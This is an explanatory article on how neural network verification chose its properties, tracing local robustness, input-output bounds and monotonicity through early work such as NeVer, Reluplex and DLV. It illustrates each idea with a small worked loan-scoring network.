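# How ease of checking shaped the properties studied in neural network verification

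## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Neural network verification means proving that a statement about a trained neural network holds for every input in a region. Testing covers only a finite list of examples, so even a perfect test result leaves open what happens between them. The field grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what its programmers intended. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the field's tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, count 3,618 problems in the latest edition.

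### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, usually has one output per class. Its users treat these outputs as scores and pick the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough.

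Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

s(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

Suppose a lender uses this network to decide loan applications. The input x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is their savings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 2, and the lender approves the loan when s ≥ 1. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 2 and gets the loan. An applicant at (0, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0 and doesn't get it, even though an applicant at (0, 1), with the same income and half the savings, scores 1 and does. This network has nine weights and constants, some of them zero, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has about 138 million.

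### The verification question

Before anybody can prove anything, somebody has to state what the network must do. In this field such a statement, a specification, pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the resulting question about a network f as:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

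For the loan network, P might be "x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 2" and Q might be "s is at most 5". The region that P describes contains infinitely many points, so the network cannot be run on each of them. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but violates Q. If it finds one, the statement is false and the engineer has a concrete failure to examine. If it can show that none exists, the statement holds across the whole region. In VNN-COMP's file format, a specification describes the counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

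The claim that s never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 2 is false, and the applicant at (2, 1), who scores 3, is a counterexample. The claim that s never exceeds 3.5 over the same range is true, but testing applicants one at a time cannot prove it.

### Soundness, completeness and loose bounds

Interval arithmetic is about the simplest way to prove a property for a whole region of inputs. It replaces each input with its range, then computes the range of every later step from the ranges that feed into it. For the loan network, with both inputs in [0, 2], the calculation goes as follows.

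| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 4 |
| x2 − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x2 − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| −2·ReLU(x2 − 1) | −2 | 0 |
| s | −2 | 4 |

Every applicant's score lies in [−2, 4], so the table proves that s never exceeds 5. The true range is narrower. When x2 is at most 1, the second ReLU unit outputs zero and s equals x1 + x2. When x2 is at least 1, s equals x1 − x2 + 2. Both expressions range from 0 to 3. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it treats the two ReLU terms as independent. A score of 4 would require x2 to be 2 in one term and at most 1 in the other, which is impossible.

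A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts, with a proof when the statement is true and a counterexample when it is false. Interval arithmetic is not complete. For example, it cannot settle whether s stays below 3.5, because its upper bound of 4 leaves open whether any real applicant scores that high, so the only correct result is "unknown". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) applies the same two terms to the formula into which a verifier translates a network. The formula is sound if it includes all of the network's behaviours, and complete if it includes no others. The range [−2, 4] is sound in this sense but not complete, because it includes every score the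 loan network can produce and some that it cannot.

A complete verifier works like the two-case calculation of the true range, on a larger scale. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose extremes over a box are easy to find. The loan network needs only two cases because x1 + x2 never goes below zero on this box. In general, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce about a billion. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that difficult properties often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. A complete verifier is therefore guaranteed to answer only if it has unlimited time, and under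 a time limit some runs end without an answer.

The leading tools combine the two methods in a scheme called branch and bound. They compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, works this way, with much tighter bounds than plain intervals. Another entrant, SuperSimple, does not split into cases. It tries to find a counterexample, then tries to prove the property from bounds alone, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

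The competition's organisers gave soundness heavy weight in the scoring. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. SobolBox, also entered in 2026, uses an unsound method. It evaluates the network at many sample points, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if those extremes satisfy it. Its developer describes these positive answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the true maximum may be higher than any output the search found.

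Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers often treat numbers as exact, whereas computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Even a sound tool may therefore prove a property only of an idealised version of the network. Ladner and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when checking counterexamples, because one that lies extremely close to the boundary of a property can become valid or invalid depending on how the software orders its operations. They call their current rule a compromise.

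### Complete and partial specifications

In ordinary software, a specification describes what a program is meant to do, and verification checks that the program does it. For example, it is easy to specify that a sorting routine must return the same items in ascending order. Albarghouthi traces the idea of verification to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short program computes the factorial of its input, so that correctness meant matching a mathematical definition. A specification is complete if it defines what counts as a right answer for every input.

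Engineers mostly turn to learning when they have no such definition. Cordeiro and colleagues give the usual criterion, that example inputs and outputs exist but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. A full definition would have to account for distance, orientation, partly hidden bodies and the natural variation in human shape and pose, among other things. Anybody who could write that definition would have much less need to train a network. There are exceptions, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance network that became the field's oldest benchmark. It stands in for a very large table of rules, and its designers used a network to save space. No such table exists for images, speech or text.

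That leaves partial specifications, which state necessary conditions for correct behaviour. Software engineers use these too. Following a null pointer (a reference that points nowhere) is an error in any program, so a tool can check for it without knowing what the program is for. Devanbu and colleagues wanted an equivalent for trained networks, a basic condition that every network should meet, and listed it as an open research problem in 2020.

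A partial specification can be worth having and still be very weak. For example, it is sensible to require that having more savings never lowers an applicant's score on the loan network. But a useless network that gives every applicant a score of 1 also meets this requirement.

Three partial specifications dominate the field:

- *Local robustness* requires the network to give the same class to every input within a fixed distance of one reference input.
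- An *input-output bound* requires inputs in a given range to produce outputs in a given range.
- *Monotonicity* requires that raising a chosen input never lowers the output.

The set of inputs within a fixed distance of a reference input is a norm ball. Verifiers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single input (the maximum norm), which makes the ball a box. If each input of the applicant at (1, 1) can move by up to 0.25, interval arithmetic gives scores between 1 and 2.5. Every applicant in the box therefore gets the loan, which proves local robustness. If each input can move by up to 0.5, the property still holds because the lowest score in the box is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 3 and the method returns "unknown". Monotonicity holds for income but fails for savings, as the applicants at (0, 1) and (0, 2) showed. It also differs from the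 other two properties in that a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs.

Local robustness is by far the most studied of the three. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most existing work takes it as the specification to check. Devanbu and colleagues explain why it has to be local. If the class had to stay the same around every possible input, overlapping boxes would link every input to every other, and the classifier could only ever give one answer. Someone therefore has to choose the reference inputs, and in practice researchers use a small sample.

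### The streetlight charge

Critics have accused work on robustness of the streetlight effect, the mistake of searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, an essay on research into tiny image changes that fool classifiers, describes letting a simple distance stand in for human perception as "a kind of streetlight error". The essay criticises the literature on attacks and defences, but verifiers use the same distances to define local robustness.

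Verification researchers have made a milder version of the complaint about their own field. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) object to "a focus on a narrow set of properties", especially local robustness. They explain that modern networks take inputs such as images and text, for which describing the right output is impractical or impossible. Local robustness stays well defined whatever the input means. They acknowledge work on fairness and on more meaningful kinds of input change, but still judge the field to be centred on robustness. The tools also contribute to this focus. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* points out that formal verification needs a property that can be written as simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, which rules out many properties of interest in the real world.

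Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification is harder than verification, and that the hard part is "asking the right questions". One can agree with him and still reject the stronger charge that researchers settled on local robustness, input-output bounds and monotonicity because their programs could check them, and that proofs of these properties establish little about whether a network behaves well in use.

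The claim that researchers chose these properties because they were easy to check is historical, and it would look weak if engineers had wanted the properties for their own reasons before any tool could prove them. Whether the properties are valuable is a separate question, since a property chosen for convenience can turn out to matter. The answer depends largely on what a proof about a box around one known input implies for inputs that arrive later. The criticism also assumes that somebody could have written down better properties precisely enough for a program to check.

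## Which properties did the first verifiers check, and who wrote them?

In most of the early papers, researchers explained their choices, so we can test directly whether they chose properties because programs could check them. Engineers who used networks as controllers wrote requirements about named physical quantities, such as distance or speed. People working on image classifiers had only pixels, which mean nothing individually, and they ended up writing properties about small regions around single images.

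### Output bounds for a robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, proved an input-output bound for a network that predicts where a robot arm's hand will be. They believed that nobody had formally verified a trained function of this kind before. The network takes the angles of the arm's six joints and returns the hand's position along one axis, in metres. It has three hidden units, which use a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with the hand between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe. They then required it never to predict a position outside that range:

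for all x in I, −0.35 ≤ ν(x) ≤ 0.35

Here ν is the network and I is the box of allowed joint angles.

Their program, NeVer, covered each unit's curve with a staircase of boxes and passed the resulting ranges through the network, much as in the interval calculation for the loan network. A solver then looked for a violation in this coarse approximation. If it found one that did not occur in the real network, NeVer made the boxes smaller and tried again.

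The network's typical error was 2.4 cm, which Pulina and Tacchella thought very satisfactory for this kind of application. Even so, NeVer found joint angles that pushed the prediction past 0.35 m, and others past 0.55 m. The tightest bound it could prove was ±0.575 m, about 64% wider than the ±0.35 m they wanted. Pulina and Tacchella then took false alarms from the coarse copy of the network, looked up the true arm positions in the simulator, and added these examples to the training data. After two rounds of this, NeVer proved a bound of ±0.355 m.

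They chose the property because an out-of-range answer is unacceptable in many applications, and gave the reach of an industrial arm and the dose of a drug as examples. They also complained that industry mostly confined neural networks to systems with the lowest safety requirements because it lacked ways to assure the networks' safety. These are engineering reasons, but the property also suited their method, which computes output ranges, and the paper doesn't show which consideration came first. A useless network with constant output would satisfy the property, just as it would satisfy the savings requirement on the loan network.

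### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known controller properties concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks replace a lookup table of the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, while the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that the networks behave sensibly.

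The system takes seven readings. For two of them the designers allowed only fixed values: the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). They trained a separate network for each combination, which makes 45. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes the other five readings as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
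- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Angles are in radians and measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

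Katz and colleagues wrote their properties as ranges for the inputs and comparisons between the scores. Two of them look like this, with s standing for a score:

| | Property 3 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760 |
| Direction of intruder | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194 |
| Heading of intruder | ψ ≥ 3.10 | −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 |
| Own speed | v_own ≥ 980 | 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 |
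| Intruder's speed | v_int ≥ 960 | 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 |
| Required scores | s(clear) > the lowest of the other four | s(clear) or s(weak left) ≤ all the others |
| Networks tested | 42 | 1 |

Under Property 3, the network must not answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. At the speeds the property covers, the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the property rules out a gross mistake but doesn't show that the advice keeps aircraft apart over a whole encounter. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

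Property 8 applies when the previous advice was "weak left" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The intruder is behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction. The network must output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict".

### Who wrote the ACAS Xu properties, and what happened to them

The appendix to *Reluplex* defines ten ACAS Xu properties, though some later papers count nine. The paper's five authors were all at Stanford, and they credit no regulator, standard or earlier document as the source. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to develop the networks. The five also thank an official of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments and support. They sorted the properties by purpose: the system should not order unnecessary turns, the regions in which it gives one piece of advice should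 contain no stray exceptions, and it should not order strong turns when the aircraft have plenty of time before they lose vertical separation.

To check a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent. It then repairs violated inequalities and inconsistent units one at a time. When it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the search into the unit's two cases. Each network has 300 units, but the reported depth of nested splits did not exceed 69 for any property. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple test queries, the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours, and Reluplex solved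 all eight.

Six of the ten properties, including property 3, held on every network that Katz and colleagues tested them on. Property 1, which caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large and covers the entire input range of the network it was tested on. Katz and colleagues ran the program in floating-point arithmetic and acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee protection against rounding errors.

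Properties 2 and 8 failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team, which included the networks' developers, had written property 2 as a requirement but decided after these failures that the behaviour was acceptable.

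The task had an unusually good source of right answers in its table. Even so, Katz and colleagues did not try to prove that the networks agree with the whole table. Full agreement might not have been the right goal, because the table has gaps between its entries and the networks sometimes did better than it. Their ten properties cover much less, and they checked 40 of the 45 networks only against properties 1 to 4. The input boxes for those four properties fill about 0.02% of the input space, if the ranges in property 7 are taken as the whole space. Volume is a crude measure, since a near head-on encounter matters more than its share of the space, but the proofs still leave nearly all of the advice from those 40 networks unchecked.

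Researchers still write properties in this way. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous system near an obstacle, where the input condition describes the dangerous situation and the output condition specifies the action to avoid. It also discusses whether some forbidden actions are only marginally unsafe, which a yes-or-no property cannot express.

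### Small changes to images

Nobody could write property 3 for a photograph, because no range of pixel values corresponds to "an aircraft straight ahead". Robustness entered the study of image classifiers through the discovery of a failure, and no verifier was involved. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make it choose some wrong class l:

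minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here x is the original image, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The second condition keeps the altered image valid.

They tried small networks that read handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters. They could solve the problem only approximately, but for every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network give the wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One of the digit networks misclassified only 1.54% of its test images, but adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half the answers correct.

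They had expected networks to withstand such changes, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. That reasoning is about pictures and the people who look at them. Withstanding small changes is also only part of what people want from a classifier. The digit classifier that was hardest to fool, needing an average distortion of 0.14, was a deliberately restricted linear model that misclassified 20% of its test images, the worst result in the comparison.

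Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples but proved nothing about any network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to produce adversarial examples and used them as extra training data. Others took similar approaches, and they often tested the improved network with the same attack they had trained it on. This measurement problem led to the next step.

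Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wanted a measure that did not depend on a particular attack. They called a network f robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Verifiers now define local robustness this way, where ‖·‖∞ is the maximum norm. Bastani and colleagues wanted ε to be small enough that the changes would not affect a person's judgement, and they set it to 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They took the maximum norm from earlier work as an established choice.

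They then wrote the network as linear constraints, with an either-or choice for each ReLU unit. The exact problem was too hard, so they searched only the region in which every unit stays in the state it has for x. For a loan applicant at (1, 0.5), that region would include only applicants with savings of at most 1. This search can find adversarial examples, but it cannot prove that none exist outside the region.

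On LeNet, a digit-recognition network, the new search still found adversarial examples within the limit for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for the older search. Two rounds of training against the older search cut its figure by a quarter, to 0.99%, but the new search's figure fell only to 6.97%. On a network for small colour photographs, the new search found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the images. These results are a good reason to care about local robustness as a property separate from any attack, whether or not a verifier can prove it.

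### How a ball around one image became a specification

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, made the link to specification explicit. They wrote that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match the labels that a person would give. They got round this in a few steps:

1. Let f be the function that gives the class a person would assign to an image. The network should agree with f, but nobody has a formula for f.
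2. Take one image x whose class is known.
3. Assume that a person would put every image in some small region around x in the same class.
4. A correct network must then give a single class throughout the region, and a program can check this without knowing anything else about f.

The third step contains all the human judgement, and the verifier cannot check it. If the assumption is right, local robustness is a necessary condition for doing the task well. If the region is too large, a verifier may report a correct change of class as a failure.

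Huang and colleagues say the region around an input x could include changes such as scratches, bad weather and a different camera angle, and they leave the choice to the user, who knows the application. Then, "for simplicity", they define the region as a norm ball, with the norm chosen by the user. Researchers who studied attacks were already using norms, although they had no need to make verification easier. Huang and colleagues also call a decision "safe" when it passes the check. The definition compares the network's answers only with its answer at x, so a network that mislabels x can be "safe" there if it mislabels the whole region in the same way.

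Their tool, DLV, handled far larger networks than Reluplex did, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, by checking less. It usually changed only some of the values inside the network, in fixed steps, and looked for a change of class. On a digit network, it found one in most cases by altering no more than 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. With a limit of 40, it could work through the whole network on some images and report no change of class. It also found a change that made a traffic-sign network classify a stop sign as a 30 mph speed limit. For a street sign given to the largest network, it altered 20,000 of about 3.2 million values and reported the decision safe.

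Katz and colleagues objected that such a result holds only if the finite set of points represents the continuous region faithfully. Huang and colleagues defended the steps by pointing out that pixels in digital images have whole-number values anyway. This defence works well for pixels, but less well for the values inside the network, which DLV mostly altered. Huang and colleagues conceded that Reluplex could check more general properties but doubted that it would scale, since their digit network had 630,016 ReLU units and an ACAS Xu network had only 300.

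### Robustness for a controller

Although they had ten properties with a physical meaning, Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks. They picked five arbitrary inputs and tried five values of the distance δ for each. Around one input the network's advice stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05, while around others it stayed the same at 0.1. They concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable distance for each input separately. The test also suits a controller less well than an image classifier, because pixels all share one scale, while the controller's single δ has to cover a distance, two angles and two speeds. The meaning of δ therefore depends on how those inputs were scaled.

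The same paper contains a stronger property. Global robustness, as Katz and colleagues defined it, requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, wherever they lie, each output differs by at most ε:

if ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ δ, then |p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε for every output

Here p₁ and p₂ are the values of the same output for the two inputs. Limiting the difference between scores, instead of requiring a fixed class, lets the scores shift gradually from one class to another. It also removes the need to choose reference inputs. To check this property, Katz and colleagues had to put two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and search the whole input space. They managed it only on small networks. For the ACAS Xu networks they reported local robustness around five points, because the tool's limits determined which property they could check.

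## What makes a property easy for a verifier to check?

A property is encodable if you can express it in the query language that existing verifiers accept, but an encodable property can still take far too long to check. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness on a full ACAS Xu network but global robustness only on small networks, although each property takes one line to write down. The loan network is small enough to show why an encodable property can take so long to check.

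### One box and one comparison

The applicant at (1, 0.5) scores 1.5 and gets the loan. Suppose each input can move by up to 0.2. To check local robustness, a verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.2
0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7
s(x1, x2) < 1

Inside the box, x2 − 1 lies between −0.7 and −0.3, so the second ReLU unit always outputs zero. The first unit receives a number between 1.1 and 1.9 and passes it through. The network reduces to s = x1 + x2, whose lowest value in the box is 1.1, so the property holds.

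This query needs one copy of the network, a range for each input and a linear comparison on the output. An input-output bound has the same form. To check whether s can exceed 3.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 2, an engineer widens the two input ranges and changes the output comparison to s > 3.5. A classifier with ten classes needs a slightly longer output condition, because a counterexample is any input for which at least one of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one.

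### What a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can express

VNN-LIB 1.0, the file format that VNN-COMP used for years, standardised this pattern. The query file contains the conditions, and a separate file in the ONNX format, a common way of storing trained networks, contains the network f. Under the competition's rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, a query has this general form:

find x such that (x ∈ B₁ or … or x ∈ Bₖ) and (C₁(f(x)) or … or Cₘ(f(x)))

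Here x is a counterexample and each B is a box. Each C is a list of linear comparisons, such as y₁ ≥ 3.5 or y₁ ≤ y₂, that must all be true.

The exact limits of version 1.0 are hard to establish. Alberti and colleagues describe it as allowing linear constraints on inputs and outputs, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it lacked. Roy and colleagues explain how such confusion could arise: the format never had a formal grammar, and developers built incompatible variants of it. The critics agree on most of the exclusions, though:

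- A query describes one run of one network, so it cannot compare two applicants or two networks.
- It can mention only inputs and outputs, and no values inside the network.
- It allows no products or curves, which rules out squares and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities.
- It cannot combine "for every" with "there is". A lender might require that for every income there is some level of savings that earns approval. The loan network meets this requirement, since savings of 1 are enough at any income. But a counterexample would be an income at which every level of savings fails, and a search for one bad input cannot establish that.
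- It has no place for the scaling that engineers apply to inputs before a network sees them. The first ACAS Xu property concerns intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the query that verifiers receive contains a rescaled number.
- It cannot refer to a data set, so each image needs its own query with its pixel values written out.

Queries can also be inconveniently long. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness query for an image classifier that takes a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical definition takes one line.

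According to Alberti and colleagues, the format's designers built it around the community's existing focus on local robustness. The format made other properties more work to submit, but it did not cause that focus.

### Comparing two runs of the network

It takes two runs of the loan network to show that monotonicity fails for savings. The applicant at (1, 1) scores 2 and the applicant at (1, 1.5) scores 1.5, and neither score is wrong by itself. Computer scientists call a property that compares two or more runs a hyperproperty.

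The standard solution is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network, as Katz and colleagues did for global robustness. For the loan network it works as follows:

1. Take three inputs: an income x1 and two savings levels a and b, each between 0 and 2.
2. Put the savings levels in order. A ReLU unit can do this, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).
3. Run one copy of the network on x1 and the lower savings level, and the other on x1 and the higher one.
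4. Subtract the first score from the second and call the result t.
5. Search for an input with t < 0.

The larger network has five ReLU units instead of two. Its inputs range over a box and its output is checked against a linear condition, so the query has the same form as a robustness query. When x1 = 1, a = 1 and b = 1.5, t is −0.5, so monotonicity fails.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, turned this construction into a general method. They put a small hand-built network in front of the copies to generate the inputs to be compared, and another behind them that outputs a non-negative number exactly when the property holds. Neither is trained. The whole assembly then has to satisfy a single output bound:

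netSat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)) ≥ 0

Here v is the number of copies and netSat is the network at the end. It can handle "and" and "or" because the minimum of several numbers is non-negative only if all of them are, and the maximum only if at least one is. Four properties fit the method like this:

| Property | Copies of f | Inputs to compare | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 2 | Two inputs that differ in one chosen value | The larger value gives at least as high a score |
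| Global robustness | 2 | Any input and a second one within δ of it | The outputs differ by at most ε |
| Lipschitz continuity | 2 | Any two inputs | The outputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs |
| Dependency fairness | One for each value of a protected attribute, such as sex | The same person with each value | Every copy gives the same class |

Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, and they themselves consider the fairness condition too simple, because a network that never receives the protected attribute satisfies it automatically.

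Their formula for monotonicity also shows how easily an encoding can fail to match its intended meaning. As printed, it orders the chosen input but lets all the other inputs differ between the two runs. For the lender, it would compare a rich applicant with few savings to a poor applicant with more. Two applicants with equal savings would need equal scores whatever their incomes, so only a network that ignored income could pass. Feeding the same x1 to both copies, as in the steps above, fixes the formula.

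The condition for global robustness must be chosen more carefully. As the argument about overlapping boxes showed, a network that gave every pair of nearby applicants the same decision would have to give all applicants the same decision. The loan network rejects the applicant at (0.49, 0.49) and accepts a neighbour at (0.5, 0.5). Because its score has no jumps, such pairs exist however small a distance counts as nearby.

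Boetius and Leue encode two ways to avoid this problem. The first, which Katz and colleagues also used, limits how much the scores can change. On the loan network, two applicants within 0.2 of each other never differ by more than 0.4 in score, so the property holds for δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. The second adds an answer for inputs near the boundary. If the lender approves scores of at least 1.2, rejects scores below 0.8 and sends the rest to a loan officer, no approved applicant is within 0.2 of a rejected one.

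Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into geometric ones such as local robustness, hyperproperties, and domain-specific ones such as those for ACAS Xu. They describe hyperproperties as requiring guarantees for any input, which conflates the size of the input region with the number of copies of the network the verifier must consider. These affect the difficulty of checking separately. Checking that s never exceeds 3.5 over the loan network's whole input range takes one copy, whereas checking monotonicity takes two even inside a tiny box.

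### What makes a query expensive

Even the plainest output bound is hard in the worst case, because a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has yes/no variables and rules such as "A or B or not C". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and give it two kinds of output:

- For each rule, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it does not.
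- For each variable, ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2a). This equals 1 only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes every output equal to 1. A fast, complete verifier would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because once we know which units are on and which are off, only a system of linear inequalities remains. Problems that are this hard to solve and this easy to check are called NP-complete, and Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is one of them.

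The inputs of the puzzle network fill a box of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5), so the puzzle can also be posed as a question about a norm ball. Local robustness is therefore no easier to check than other output bounds in the worst case, but it is easier in practice because it is usually checked on smaller balls.

In the small box around (1, 0.5), neither unit of the loan network could change state, so the verifier had only one case to consider. A second case appears once the box's radius exceeds 0.5, and there are also two cases over the whole input range. Widening the box makes the claim stronger but harder to check, so a researcher who wants many proofs has a reason to keep the box small.

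The number of inputs also affects how easy a property is to check, because some verifiers split the input box into smaller boxes and check each one separately. Halving every input range once gives 4 boxes for the loan network, 32 for an ACAS Xu network, and about 10²³⁶ for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, so nobody can cover image space this way. Modern tools are quick on ACAS Xu. Alberti and colleagues ran the verifier nnenum on all ten properties, each on one network, and it settled nine of them within seven seconds. On the tenth, property 7, Reluplex had run out of time, but nnenum found a counterexample in about two minutes.

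A second copy of the network squares the number of possible cases. It also makes simple bounds much looser. For global robustness on the loan network with δ = 0.2, the true difference between scores is at most 0.4. But interval arithmetic gives each copy a score between −2 and 4, and from those ranges alone the difference could be as large as 6.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes how to avoid much of this loss by bounding the differences between matching units. On the loan network, x1 + x2 can differ by at most 0.4 between the two runs, and x2 − 1 by at most 0.2. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so the scores differ by at most 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The paper's tool, SABRE, then splits on whether a difference is positive or negative. Splitting on which applicant has more savings lowers the bound to 0.6, which is still above the true 0.4, and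 SABRE is incomplete in the same way. On 817 problems, SABRE solved more, and faster, than methods that split on individual units.

### Moving the property into the network

The early verifiers accepted even fewer properties than VNN-LIB 1.0 does. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) report in *DNNV* that Reluplex and Neurify had their properties written directly into the code. To check a different property, a Neurify user had to write new code and recompile. A third verifier, MIPVerify, handled only local robustness.

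Shriver and colleagues changed the network so that verifiers built for local robustness could check other properties. In one example, if a clothing classifier labels an image a coat, its score for "pullover" should be no lower than its score for "sneaker". Their program adds layers after the output that test this condition and sort the result into two classes, "violation" and "no violation". The verifier then checks ordinary local robustness, meaning that every input in the region must stay in the "no violation" class. Together with some simplifications of the networks, this raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could run from 30% to 74%.

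The same approach handles conditions that mix inputs with outputs. Suppose the lender requires that the score never exceed income plus savings. An engineer can carry x1 and x2 forward to the output layer and define a new output, s − x1 − x2, which must never be positive. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks copy inputs to the output layer, and another builds the power-flow equations of an electricity grid into the network. Agate, a 2026 entrant whose developer co-wrote *DNNV*, merges each network and its specification into a single model before it starts verification.

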